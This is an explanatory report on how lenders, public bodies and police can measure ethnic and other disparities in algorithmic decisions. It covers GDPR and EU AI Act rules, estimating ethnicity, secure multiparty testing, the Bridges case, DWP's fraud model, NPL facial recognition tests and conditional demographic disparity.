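Suppose a lender in the EU complies with Article 4a. It collects the ethnicity of 850 applicants, finds that it approves too few people in group B, and lowers the cut-off for that group. If an applicant from group A sues for direct discrimination, the lender might reply that EU law expressly permits it to process ethnicity for "bias detection and correction".

That reply should fail because Article 4a lifts a ban in data protection law, and the preamble explains it entirely in those terms. The article does not amend the equality directives or create a new defence to direct discrimination. It would also be odd to read a rule whose purpose includes preventing unlawful discrimination as permission to discriminate.

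A Spanish law journal article, *Processing special categories of personal data* (2026), asks whether Article 10(5) was itself a positive action measure. Testing should not qualify as positive action, since a lender that counts approvals by ethnicity gives nobody an advantage. Once the lender uses the data to prefer someone, it has to satisfy the conditions from cases such as *Marschall* and *Abrahamsson*, even if it obtained the data lawfully.

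*Test-Achats* left insurers in a similar position with sex, which they may record but not use to set individual premiums.

Data protection law can also block a use of protected attributes that equality law permits. A British employer that relies on section 159 of the Equality Act to break a tie by ethnicity has to know both candidates' ethnicity when it decides. It may well have that information on equality monitoring forms, but if it collected the forms under paragraph 8, it cannot use them to choose between the candidates. It would need another exception, most likely explicit consent, which regulators distrust in recruitment.

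## Can disparities be measured without recording who belongs to which group?

Disparities can be measured only to a limited extent without recording who belongs to which group. A lender that doesn't want to record its applicants' ethnicity can estimate it from other details, have someone else collect it, or train its model without it. But every method that measures a gap between ethnic groups of real applicants needs ethnicity data somewhere, real or estimated, and data protection law usually still applies. Training methods that avoid such data altogether can't be used to measure the gap.

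### Estimating ethnicity from names and addresses

In the US, lenders generally cannot require applicants for a credit card or car loan to state their race, but they still have to show that they don't discriminate. Regulators have therefore estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) reports that such estimates supported a $98 million fine against a car loan company.

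Suppose census data show that 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and the rest to group A. Members of group B are also three times as likely as members of group A to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant belongs to group B are then

(0.4 / 0.6) × 3 = 2

or two to one, which is a probability of 67%. If group B makes up 20% of the population, the address alone would have given 43%. The multiplication is valid only if surname and address are independent within each group. It goes wrong if, say, the members of group B with this surname mostly live in other parts of the country.

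The lender can then use the 67% to put the applicant in group B, or to count the applicant as two thirds of a member of group B and one third of a member of group A. Chen and colleagues show how much this choice matters with the example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. Each neighbourhood has 100 residents, and group A makes up 70% of the rich one and 30% of the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B. If the lender puts all residents in their more likely group, the rates appear to be 100% and 0%, while splitting each resident between the groups gives the true rates.

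It doesn't always do so. In the earlier north–south example, group A makes up 80% of the north and 20% of the south. The table compares the true gap in approval rates, in percentage points, with what the lender would estimate from area alone.

| | True gap | Everyone put in the likelier group | Everyone counted in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff approve 60% of A and 30% of B in both areas | 30 | 18 | 10.8 |
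| Blind model approves the north and refuses the south | 60 | 100 | 60 |

The staff are treating neighbours differently because of their group, which is the most blatant kind of discrimination. The estimates miss much of it because they assign the same mix of groups to everyone in an area. Chen and colleagues prove that counting each person fractionally towards each group gives the correct disparity for a model that doesn't use group membership, if the estimate of membership uses every input the model uses. Lenders will rarely meet this condition, since census tables link ethnicity to surnames and areas but not to an applicant's debts.

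The error can also overstate a gap. In another of their examples, a lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, and assigning everyone to the more likely group turns a true gap of 10 points into one of 46. So a lender that had already lowered its cut-off for group B might look much worse than it was.

Chen and colleagues also tested both approaches on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. When they inferred race from neighbourhood alone, assigning each applicant to the most likely group overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while counting each applicant partly in each group understated them. Requiring 90% certainty before assigning anyone to a group made the overstatement worse and left out 63% of applicants. In the first row of the table both estimates are too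 low, so the two results can't be relied on as upper and lower limits.

*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses quantification, which estimates how common a group is among approved and refused applicants without having to label each person correctly. In a simple version, suppose a tool labels 80% of group B as group B, but also 10% of group A. If it puts that label on 24% of the 700 people a lender approved, the true share is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. If it puts that label on 38% of the 300 people refused, the true share is 40%. Group B's approval rate is therefore 54% and group A's is 76%, whereas the uncorrected labels give 60% and 74%. This works if the tool's error rates are the same for approved and refused people, and if somebody has measured those rates on people whose ethnicity is known.

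#### How well the tools work in the UK

Many popular tools for guessing ethnicity are American and use American ethnic categories. *Algorithmic Bias* (LeClair, Parker and Young, 2023), a review for the UK government, examined six tools that might work in Britain. It used each tool's error rate as a rough guide to the smallest bias the tool could detect. The error rate was about 2% for the best tools that guess gender from names, but 27% and 29% for two tools that guess race or origin. The review relied on published accuracy figures rather than new tests, and the 29% is for guessing country of origin, not ethnicity.

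An error rate is also a poor guide to how a tool will distort a gap. Suppose group B makes up 10% of applicants and a tool labels 90% of each group correctly. Half of the people it labels as group B will belong to group A. If its mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions, a true gap of 12 points will appear to be about 6. Mistakes may also be concentrated in the groups that most need checking. LeClair and colleagues cite a review in which tools that infer gender from names did much worse on Chinese names written in the Roman alphabet.

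#### Is an estimated ethnicity special category data?

Estimating ethnicity does not avoid the GDPR's ban on processing special category data, because the ban covers data "revealing" ethnicity. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) cites the Court of Justice's 2022 judgment in case C-184/20 on this point. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, and they could include the name of the person's partner, from which a reader could often work out the person's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing information that indirectly reveals sexual orientation counts as processing special category data.

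A surname usually gives only a probability of someone's ethnicity, and if every surname counted as ethnicity data, so would every customer list. But the lender calculates that probability in order to sort people by ethnicity, which makes its position difficult. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation concluded in *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* (2023) that deliberate inference of this kind will probably involve special category data whether or not the guesses are right. The lender would therefore need the same exception as if it had asked people for their ethnicity, either Article 4a in the EU or the equality monitoring condition in the UK.

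### Comparing areas and inventing customers

The Financial Conduct Authority's study of motor insurance compared neighbourhoods instead of estimating any individual's ethnicity. CDEI is more comfortable with this kind of analysis, provided the areas are large enough that nobody can identify the people in them. But a comparison of areas can't detect an insurer that charges two neighbours different prices because of their ethnicity.

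Researchers can also test for disparities with invented customers, which requires nobody's ethnicity data. When Citizens Advice requested its 649 car insurance quotes, it varied the customers' names as well as their postcodes, and found no significant difference between names within the same postcode. Such a test gives good evidence about whether a name changes the price, but it cannot measure what real customers of each group pay. The two methods are useful together because each covers something the other misses.

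### Asking a sample of people

A lender that can rely on one of the legal exceptions may do better to ask people directly, and it only needs to ask some of them. Let p be the approval rate in each group and w the group's share of those who answer. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level, the number of answers it needs is about

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A)/w_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/w_B] / (p_A − p_B)²

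The lender needs about 4,400 answers to detect a gap of five percentage points, between 78% and 73%, when one applicant in six belongs to the minority. If 60% of people reply, it has to survey about 7,300 applicants. For a group that makes up 2% of applicants, it needs about 31,500 answers. Many lenders don't have that many applicants in a year.

Combining characteristics, as in a comparison of Black women with everyone else, makes the groups smaller still. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be for its test to detect a disadvantage. If an employer rejects 90% of all applicants, the test cannot detect a disadvantage to a group with fewer than 35 members, even if the employer rejects all of them. A test that finds no disadvantage to a smaller group is therefore not evidence of fairness.

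A larger sample reduces random error but does not correct for the people who decline to answer. The UK Statistics Authority's *What are the critical data gaps?* notes that even some official datasets lack ethnicity for more than 20% of cases, and that the direction of any bias is unknown unless somebody finds out whose ethnicity is missing.

The lender knows whom it approved, so it can still compare the approval rates of people who answered the survey and people who didn't. In the earlier example, where refused minority applicants were half as likely to reply as everyone else, the survey suggested that the minority had the higher approval rate. But the lender had approved 78% of the people who answered and only 73% of those who didn't. That difference should stop the lender from trusting the survey, although the lender could not work out the true gap from it.

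People's willingness to share demographic data depends on who is asking. CDEI found that 65% of the British public would be comfortable giving it to the government for fairness checks, and that people were most reluctant to give it to large technology and social media companies.

### Trusted third parties

In 2017, Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed that a trusted third party could hold the sensitive data. Someone seeking a loan would apply to the lender as usual, then follow a link to give their ethnicity to the third party. The lender would send its decisions to the third party, which would match them with the ethnicity records and return only the approval rate for each group.

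A third party that collects the data can measure anything the lender could measure itself, including equalised odds if the lender later sends repayment records. Using a third party may also improve response rates. *Demographic Data Survey Full Report* covers 4,046 UK adults and includes one experiment on third parties that collect data and another on organisations that infer it. According to CDEI's account of its public attitudes research, 65% were comfortable giving their data to a third party, and a consumer rights group was the most popular choice. Only 36% were comfortable with inference.

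Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) point out two drawbacks in *Blind Justice*: people still have to disclose their ethnicity to somebody, who may be hacked, and the lender may have to show its model to an outsider. Another problem is that Article 4a covers providers and deployers of AI systems, and an independent auditor is normally neither. In the EU, the auditor would probably have to rely on explicit consent, though people can give that more freely to an organisation that isn't deciding whether to lend them money. The UK's equality monitoring condition is not limited to providers and deployers.

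In 2023, CDEI knew of no organisation in the UK that offered such a service. It suggested the main reason was commercial, since firms test for bias for legal and ethical reasons and few would pay for help. The working examples it found were American. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology holds photographs along with people's age, sex, race and country of birth, and uses them to test face recognition software.

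Airbnb wanted to know whether hosts rejected guests because of race. It first grouped guests' records so that each was indistinguishable from several others. It then sent guests' first names and photographs to a research partner, which recorded each guest's perceived race. Before storing the returned data, Airbnb altered it so that the records in a group never all had the same race. Perceived race was arguably a better measure here than self-reported race, because hosts who discriminate act on the race they perceive.

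### Testing with encrypted data

Kilbertus and colleagues designed a system in which nobody except the applicant ever sees the applicant's ethnicity. It splits the answer between the lender and a regulator. With small numbers, it works like this:

1. Each applicant's browser codes their group as 1 for group B or 0 for group A, and picks a random number between 0 and 99.
2. The browser sends the random number to the regulator, and sends the lender the code minus the random number, adding 100 if the result is negative.
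3. The lender and the regulator each add up their numbers for the approved applicants.
4. They combine the two totals, the random numbers cancel out, and the last two digits are the number of approved applicants in group B.

Suppose three approved applicants have the codes 1, 0 and 1, and their random numbers are 37, 80 and 15. The regulator receives the random numbers, which add up to 132. The lender receives 64, 20 and 86, which add up to 170. The two totals add up to 302, and the last two digits, 02, give the number of applicants in group B. Neither party could have learned this alone, because each number it received looks random.

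The real system uses a range of 2⁶⁴ instead of 100, and a more elaborate joint calculation that can both test a model and train one under a fairness constraint. It also guards against a lender that gets one model approved and then uses another. When the regulator certifies a model, the regulator receives a kind of digital fingerprint of it that doesn't reveal how the model works. An applicant who is refused a mortgage can later ask the regulator to check that the certified model would have made the same decision.

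The privacy guarantee assumes that the lender and the regulator follow the procedure and don't pool their numbers. They also have to limit the queries they run, because if the lender ran the count twice, the second time with one extra person, the difference would reveal that person's group. Encryption doesn't correct for people who lie or refuse to answer, and it makes it harder to explore the data for the cause of a gap.

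It is uncertain whether encrypting ethnicity data avoids the GDPR's ban on processing it. The lender cannot learn anyone's ethnicity from a random-looking number alone, so it could argue that it holds no ethnicity data. But the two parties hold these numbers to calculate something about ethnicity, so a cautious lawyer would still look for an exception to the ban. Encryption would at least make it easier to show that the processing was strictly necessary and secure.

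Large companies have used related techniques. CDEI reports that Meta can test its products for racial bias without access to identifiable data because it splits the work between several outside organisations, which return encrypted results. According to Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data*, Apple included ways to detect bias when it let people in some US states add identity cards to their iPhones. So private testing is practical for companies with large engineering teams, but a small lender would need somebody to offer it as a service.

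### Synthetic data

Article 4a requires an organisation to consider synthetic data first, but synthetic data can't reveal a gap that nobody has measured. Suppose the lender in the north–south example gives each real applicant an artificial ethnicity, drawn at random from the mix in their area. On average, the records would show a gap of 10.8 points instead of 30, the same error as in the table above. Anonymising real records protects people from later leaks, but somebody still has to collect the data.

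Synthetic data are more useful to developers who want to add examples of under-represented people to their training data. CDEI left synthetic data out of its detailed analysis because it focused mainly on organisations that want to test a service on their own customers.

### Protecting the worst-off without knowing who they are

Ordinary training can neglect a small group because it minimises the average error. In 2018, Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a method that concentrates on the cases with the largest errors, whichever group they come from. They were concerned that people who get poor results from a service stop using it, which leaves even less data about them for the next model.

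The guarantee holds because, if group B makes up 20% of applicants, its average error can't be greater than that of the 20% of applicants for whom the model does worst. Training that lowers the average error of this worst-served 20% therefore lowers the maximum possible average error for group B.

The ceiling can be too high to be useful. If a model makes the wrong prediction for 30 out of 100 applicants, the 20 worst-off applicants all have wrong predictions, so the model could be wrong about every member of group B and still meet the guarantee. Some of those mistakes may also be due to chance, which no training can remove. In 2020, Preethi Lahoti and colleagues tried to deal with this by training a second model to find types of case in which the first makes many mistakes, and giving those cases more weight. This helps a disadvantaged group only if its members have something in common in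 the recorded data.

These methods are the easiest to defend in law, because the developer neither holds ethnicity data nor treats anyone differently by ethnicity. But they can't show that group B's approval rate is 66% and group A's is 78%, or that training has narrowed the gap. They also don't help when the training data consist of prejudiced decisions, since a model that copies those decisions perfectly has no errors to correct.

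In *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning*, Veale, Binns and Van Kleek (2018) suggest software that helps developers look for unexpected clusters in their data and consider who might be in them, using whatever partial information they have. This could help a lender decide where to investigate, but confirming that a cluster consists mainly of one ethnic group would again require ethnicity data.

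### The UK's demographic data programme

The UK government spent several years looking for better ways for organisations to get demographic data to monitor bias. The work began with a call for views, CDEI's *Enabling responsible access to demographic data for algorithmic bias detection* (2022). The 2023 report concluded that asking people directly would probably remain the best option for many organisations, and that UK law allows this in most circumstances. It accepted estimating these characteristics when an estimate reveals bias better than the real characteristic would (as at Airbnb), when nobody is identifiable, or when there is no realistic better alternative. It advised against estimating sexual orientation at all.

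CDEI hoped to explore third-party services through a competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The Open University, one of the winners, reported that four of the 75 entries received funding. In January 2025, before the results came out, the government merged CDEI's successor, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, into other teams, as the unit announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025).

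*The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), published that December by DSIT, the government's technology department, reported the findings and covered projects in higher education, finance, healthcare and recruitment. The Open University's project dealt with software that analyses students' progress, and piloted a version that students could consult themselves. UK universities routinely collect data on their students' ethnicity, so this project did not face the lender's problem of obtaining it.

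## When must an organisation test for disparities, and which measure counts in law?

Public authorities in Great Britain have a duty to consider equality in everything they do, so a police force or government department that never checked its model for bias would probably break equality law. A private lender does not break that law merely by never checking.

### The public sector equality duty

Section 149 of the *Equality Act 2010* requires a public authority to "have due regard to the need to" eliminate discrimination and other conduct that the Act prohibits, advance equality of opportunity between people who share a protected characteristic and people who don't, and foster good relations between them. A private company that carries out a public function, such as running a prison, has the same duty for that work.

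The duty concerns how an authority makes decisions. An authority that has seriously considered the effect on ethnic minorities can adopt a policy that disadvantages them without breaching the duty, although the policy could still be unlawful indirect discrimination under section 19.

Under section 149(6), complying with the duty "may involve treating some persons more favourably than others", but this does not permit conduct that the *Equality Act 2010* otherwise prohibits. So a council whose housing model underrates ethnic minority applicants cannot rely on the duty to justify a lower cut-off for them. The duty may be a reason to consider positive action, but the council would still have to meet the conditions in section 158.

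### The Bridges case

The Court of Appeal applied the duty to an algorithm in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times at large public events. Cameras filmed passers-by, and software compared each face with those of 400 to 800 people on a watchlist. Each comparison produced a similarity score. If the score reached a threshold, an officer looked at both pictures and decided whether to send colleagues to speak to the person. The force may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said the cameras had filmed him twice, once on a shopping street and once at a defence exhibition.

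Bridges argued that the force had never found out whether the software made more mistakes about women or ethnic minorities. The lower court had dismissed this as speculation, since nobody had evidence that this software was biased. The Court of Appeal said this reasoning "put the cart before the horse", because the purpose of the duty is to stop authorities from overlooking such information.

The force did have some figures from one of its officers, who had reviewed 290 alerts and found that 208 were false. Alerts about women were false more often than those about men (82% against 66%), partly because two women on the watchlist had such generic features that many faces resembled theirs. White north Europeans accounted for 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones. The officer concluded there was no bias.

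The Court rejected this evidence because nobody knew the sex or ethnicity of the people who had walked past without causing an alert. About three of the 208 false alerts concerned people who were not white north European. If such people made up 1.5% of the crowd, the software was as likely to misidentify them as anyone else. If they made up 0.5%, it was three times as likely, and if they made up 10%, about a seventh as likely. The force could not check the crowd's make-up because it deleted the data of people who did not match, to protect their privacy.

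The force also relied on the officer who checked each match. The Court answered that people misidentify faces too, and that a human check did not establish whether the software was biased.

The supplier, a subsidiary of NEC, said it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and on a wide range of ethnicities. It withheld the details as commercially sensitive. The Court thought the refusal might be understandable but held that the force still had to meet its own duty, which it could not delegate to a supplier. The force had "never sought to satisfy themselves", directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable bias by race or sex. The force had therefore breached section 149, even though it was only running a trial.

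The Court did not find that the software was biased, or say what kind of test would have been enough. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public Sector Equality Duty and bias in algorithms* (2020) cautiously concludes that public bodies must take reasonable steps to detect bias. They can do this without a supplier's training data, by running the software on photographs of people whose sex and ethnicity they know. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* describes how South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later did this with the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute.

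### Private firms and the AI Act

A 1999 report on the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, found institutional racism in the Metropolitan Police. Parliament responded the following year by creating the first version of the public sector duty, but it has never extended the duty to private firms in general.

A private firm must still avoid discriminating, and it can lose an indirect discrimination case over a disparity it never measured, because section 19 does not require intention. That gives it some reason to test. But customers can rarely see a disparity that the firm hasn't measured, and test results could become evidence against the firm. Regulators, which are public authorities and have the duty themselves, add some pressure. The Financial Conduct Authority could study motor insurance prices by neighbourhood even though no insurer had to.

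The EU's AI Act will go further for providers of high-risk systems. From 2 December 2027, Article 10(2)(f) will require the provider of a recruitment or credit scoring system to examine its training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Article 10(2)(g) will require "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" any biases the provider finds. For AI built into certain regulated products, both duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

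Section 149 requires an authority to consider a problem, whereas point (g) requires a provider to act on it. But Article 10 applies only to providers and concerns their data. It does not require a bank that buys a credit model to test the model on the bank's own customers, although Article 4a now allows the bank to hold ethnicity data for that purpose. Neither point (f) nor point (g) specifies a fairness metric or a maximum gap. Point (f) refers to discrimination that EU law prohibits, so a provider must use equality law to decide which biases matter.

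### How a government department tested its fraud model

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of Britain's benefits system, uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans for people waiting for their first payment. The model scores each request and refers the riskiest to staff. The staff decide whether to pay, but are not told that a model made the referral.

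DWP at first told Parliament briefly that its results did "not present any immediate concerns", according to *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The charity then obtained the department's February 2024 analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis showed statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality.

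DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025) covers requests for advances from April 2024 to March 2025. The department tested only age as a protected characteristic, because it knew every claimant's date of birth. It asks claimants optional questions about their other characteristics, but fewer than 70% of those the model referred had given usable answers. Below that level, the department considers the risk of bias from missing answers too high. It also compared claimants by nationality, reported illness and whether they claimed as a couple, but said that none of these was a protected characteristic.

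That is wrong for nationality, because the Equality Act defines race to include it. The Act has exceptions for some official decisions based on nationality, but they do not change the definition.

In the table, a figure of 2 means that something is twice as likely for this group as for the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Referral by the model | Refusal by staff after a referral |
|---|---|---|---|
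| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 comes from an unusual group that makes up only about 0.1% of the requests. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying. The model refers them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, yet staff are much less likely to find anything wrong.

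DWP treated a result as good if both figures were above 1 or both were below 1. By this test, the model works well for couples and needs attention for non-UK nationals. A second test, which compares how often staff refuse referred people in each group, reverses both conclusions. Staff refuse referred couples only about a quarter as often as referred single people, but they refuse referred UK and non-UK nationals at almost the same rate. A third test compares how often the model flags a request that staff then approve. Non-UK nationals are more than twice as likely to have such a request, so the nationality result looks bad again. The department had to choose between these tests, and the law did not specify which to use.

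All of these tests also use the staff's decisions as the correct answers. If staff are more suspicious of foreign claimants, the last column will overstate the model's accuracy for those claimants.

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it and repeat the analysis. It noted that, for requests staff went on to approve, a referral delayed payment by a median of one day. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports disparities in several of the department's pilot models too.

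The IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, has since looked at confidential information about the model. In August it said it was satisfied that the model does not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor. That is reassuring about direct discrimination, but proxies could still lead the model to refer non-UK nationals more often. The IMA also still cited the July 2025 assessment, made before the promised retraining.

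### Testing police facial recognition

British police also use facial recognition after a crime. They compare a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, and run around 25,000 such searches a month. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the algorithm used in these searches, which comes from the German company Cognitec.

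The Laboratory avoided the gap in the South Wales evidence by recruiting people whose characteristics it knew. It compared photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets, with about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnicity. In some searches, the database contained another picture of the volunteer, which the algorithm should have found. In the others, it contained no picture of the volunteer, so any result above the threshold was a false match.

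| Threshold | Correct match found: Asian / Black / white | False match returned: Asian / Black / white |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% / 86.9% / 91.3% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% / 96.8% / 96.9% | 0.2% / 0.6% / 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% / 99.2% / 98.7% | 4.0% / 5.5% / 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 100% / 99.5% / 99.1% | 18.6% / 23.7% / 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 100% / 99.8% / 99.7% | 43.7% / 51.0% / 11.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black volunteers produced a false match more than 100 times as often as searches for white volunteers. At 0.70 the ratio was about four to one, but the gap between the two rates had grown from 5 percentage points to 39. Lowering the threshold therefore improves the ratio but exposes far more people to false matches, especially Black and Asian people. The ratio at 0.80 is also unreliable, because the false match rate for white volunteers is so low that its standard error is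 as large as the rate itself.

Comparing ethnic groups alone hides another difference. At 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

A false match puts at risk the person in the database whom the algorithm wrongly suggests, not the person in the search picture. Most people wrongly suggested belong to the same demographic group as the person in the search picture, so the mix of search pictures also affects which groups bear that risk. When the Laboratory gave every group an equal number of pictures and used a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches. When it reweighted the pictures to match arrests, their share fell to 9%, which is still high given that Black women account for only about 1% of the arrests it used.

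The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) does not give the threshold the police use, but it says that at this setting the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the Laboratory's test, the algorithm reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the disparities were substantial. Police had once raised the threshold to reduce the bias. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces got this change reversed after complaining that it produced fewer potential suspects. A longer extract from the article, on the site Briefly, adds that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%.

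The duty to look for bias was slow to have an effect here. The Home Office upgraded the algorithm in 2021, after *Bridges*, but did not commission the test until late 2023. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The ICO, the data protection regulator, heard only in late November 2025 and called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

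The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant demographic differences. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence.

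Results for live facial recognition are better. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* summarises a test at three thresholds and reports no statistically significant demographic differences at the two higher ones. It gives no result for the lowest threshold, and no error rates. Essex Police paused its live deployments after finding possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The government announced plans for a statute on these technologies and an independent body to enforce standards in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

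### How courts decide whether a disparity matters

Neither British nor EU law sets a numerical threshold above which a disparity becomes unlawful. A claimant has to show only a "particular disadvantage", which the organisation may then justify.

#### The comparison group

The size of a disparity can depend on the comparison group. In 2025, South Wales Police officers used a phone app to check the faces of 271 people, 24% of whom were from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports that ethnic minorities make up about 7% of the area's population and 11% of the people arrested there. Officers were about four times as likely to scan someone from an ethnic minority as someone white if the comparison is with the population, and about 2.6 times as likely if it is with the people arrested.

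Neither the resident population nor the people arrested are obviously the right comparison group. The population is too broad because most residents give the police no reason to scan them. But if officers arrest people from ethnic minorities too readily, arrest figures are a biased benchmark. A court would have to decide which differences between the people being compared are material under section 23 of the Equality Act.

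British courts usually start by comparing outcomes among everyone to whom the rule applies. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a test before they could be promoted, and candidates from ethnic minorities passed about 40% as often as white candidates. Nobody knew why, but the Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference, which helps anyone challenging a model whose workings are obscure.

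EU law does not easily cover disparities tied to a combination of characteristics, such as the high error rate for Black women. Weerts and colleagues' 2023 paper on EU law cites *Parris*, in which the Court of Justice held that a rule could not discriminate on the combined grounds of age and sexual orientation if it did not discriminate on either ground alone. A Black woman could still rely on the gap between Black and white people or between women and men, but both are smaller than the gap she faces.

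#### The size of the gap

*Seymour-Smith* (1999) shows how flexible the test is. British employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, and in 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition. The Court of Justice thought this gap did not look considerable on its face, but added that a smaller disparity could be enough if it persisted over a long period. The House of Lords then held by a majority that the disparity had lasted long enough to count, though the government could justify it.

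DWP instead used fixed limits, calling a disparity "notable" if the ratio between two groups was below 0.80 or above 1.25. This is a version of the four-fifths rule, which comes from American employment guidelines of 1978 and has never been a legal limit in Britain. If these limits are applied to *Seymour-Smith*, the result depends on which outcome is compared. Women were 0.89 times as likely as men to qualify, which is within the limits, but 1.38 times as likely not to qualify, which is outside them.

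Statistical significance can't substitute for a legal limit either. It helps to show whether a gap could be due to chance, but even a trivial gap will be significant with hundreds of thousands of benefit claims, and an important gap may not be significant with only 401 volunteers.

Weerts and colleagues explain that in EU law a claimant has to raise a reasonable suspicion that a rule disadvantages a protected group, and that statistics are one way to do this. Claimants may therefore not need statistics. Once they have raised a reasonable suspicion, the burden of proof moves to the organisation.

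#### Justification and less harmful alternatives

When the organisation tries to justify its rule, a court will ask whether something less harmful would have worked. Fraud prevention is a legitimate aim, and DWP says its model finds fraud about three times as effectively as random checks. But Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years. A one-day delay is a minor harm, but the saving to weigh against it is also modest. If a retrained model catches as much fraud with smaller disparities, the old one will be hard to defend.

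The same question applies to the police threshold. In the Laboratory's test, raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 cut false matches for Black volunteers from 5.5% to 0.6%, while correct matches fell only from 99.0% to 97.4%. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, and CCTV pictures often aren't, so a higher threshold may lose many more correct matches in practice. The drop from 56% to 14% in searches with a possible match doesn't show how many of the lost matches were correct. If someone sued, the police would have to produce that evidence.

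A metric such as demographic parity cannot capture any of this reasoning. The same gap in selection rates may be lawful for one employer and unlawful for another, because only the second had a workable alternative.

### Conditional demographic disparity

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell nevertheless proposed a standard measure in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). They agree that judges decide these cases in context and that software cannot, but they think a common starting point would help courts and developers. They base the measure on the Court of Justice's practice of comparing how a rule affects the disadvantaged group and everyone else.

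They begin with demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the refusals with its share of the approvals. For group b, with Ŷ = 0 for a refusal and Ŷ = 1 for an approval:

DD = P(A = b | Ŷ = 0) − P(A = b | Ŷ = 1)

A positive result means that the group has more than its share of refusals. The next step is to make the same comparison among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as applicants for the same kind of loan. To summarise the results in one number, a developer can average them, weighting each category i by its number of applicants nᵢ out of a total of n:

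CDD = Σ (nᵢ / n) × DDᵢ

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each group. Most of group A want small loans, and most of group B want large ones.

| | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | B's share of refusals | B's share of approvals | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Large loans | 10 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 85% | 71% | 14 points |
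| All loans | 74 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 70% | 35% | 35 points |

Each type of loan has 100 applicants, so the conditional disparity is the average of 0 and 14, or 7 points. Most of the original 35 points arose because group B applied for the loans that the lender refuses more often. The lender should look for the remaining problem among its large loans, where it approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

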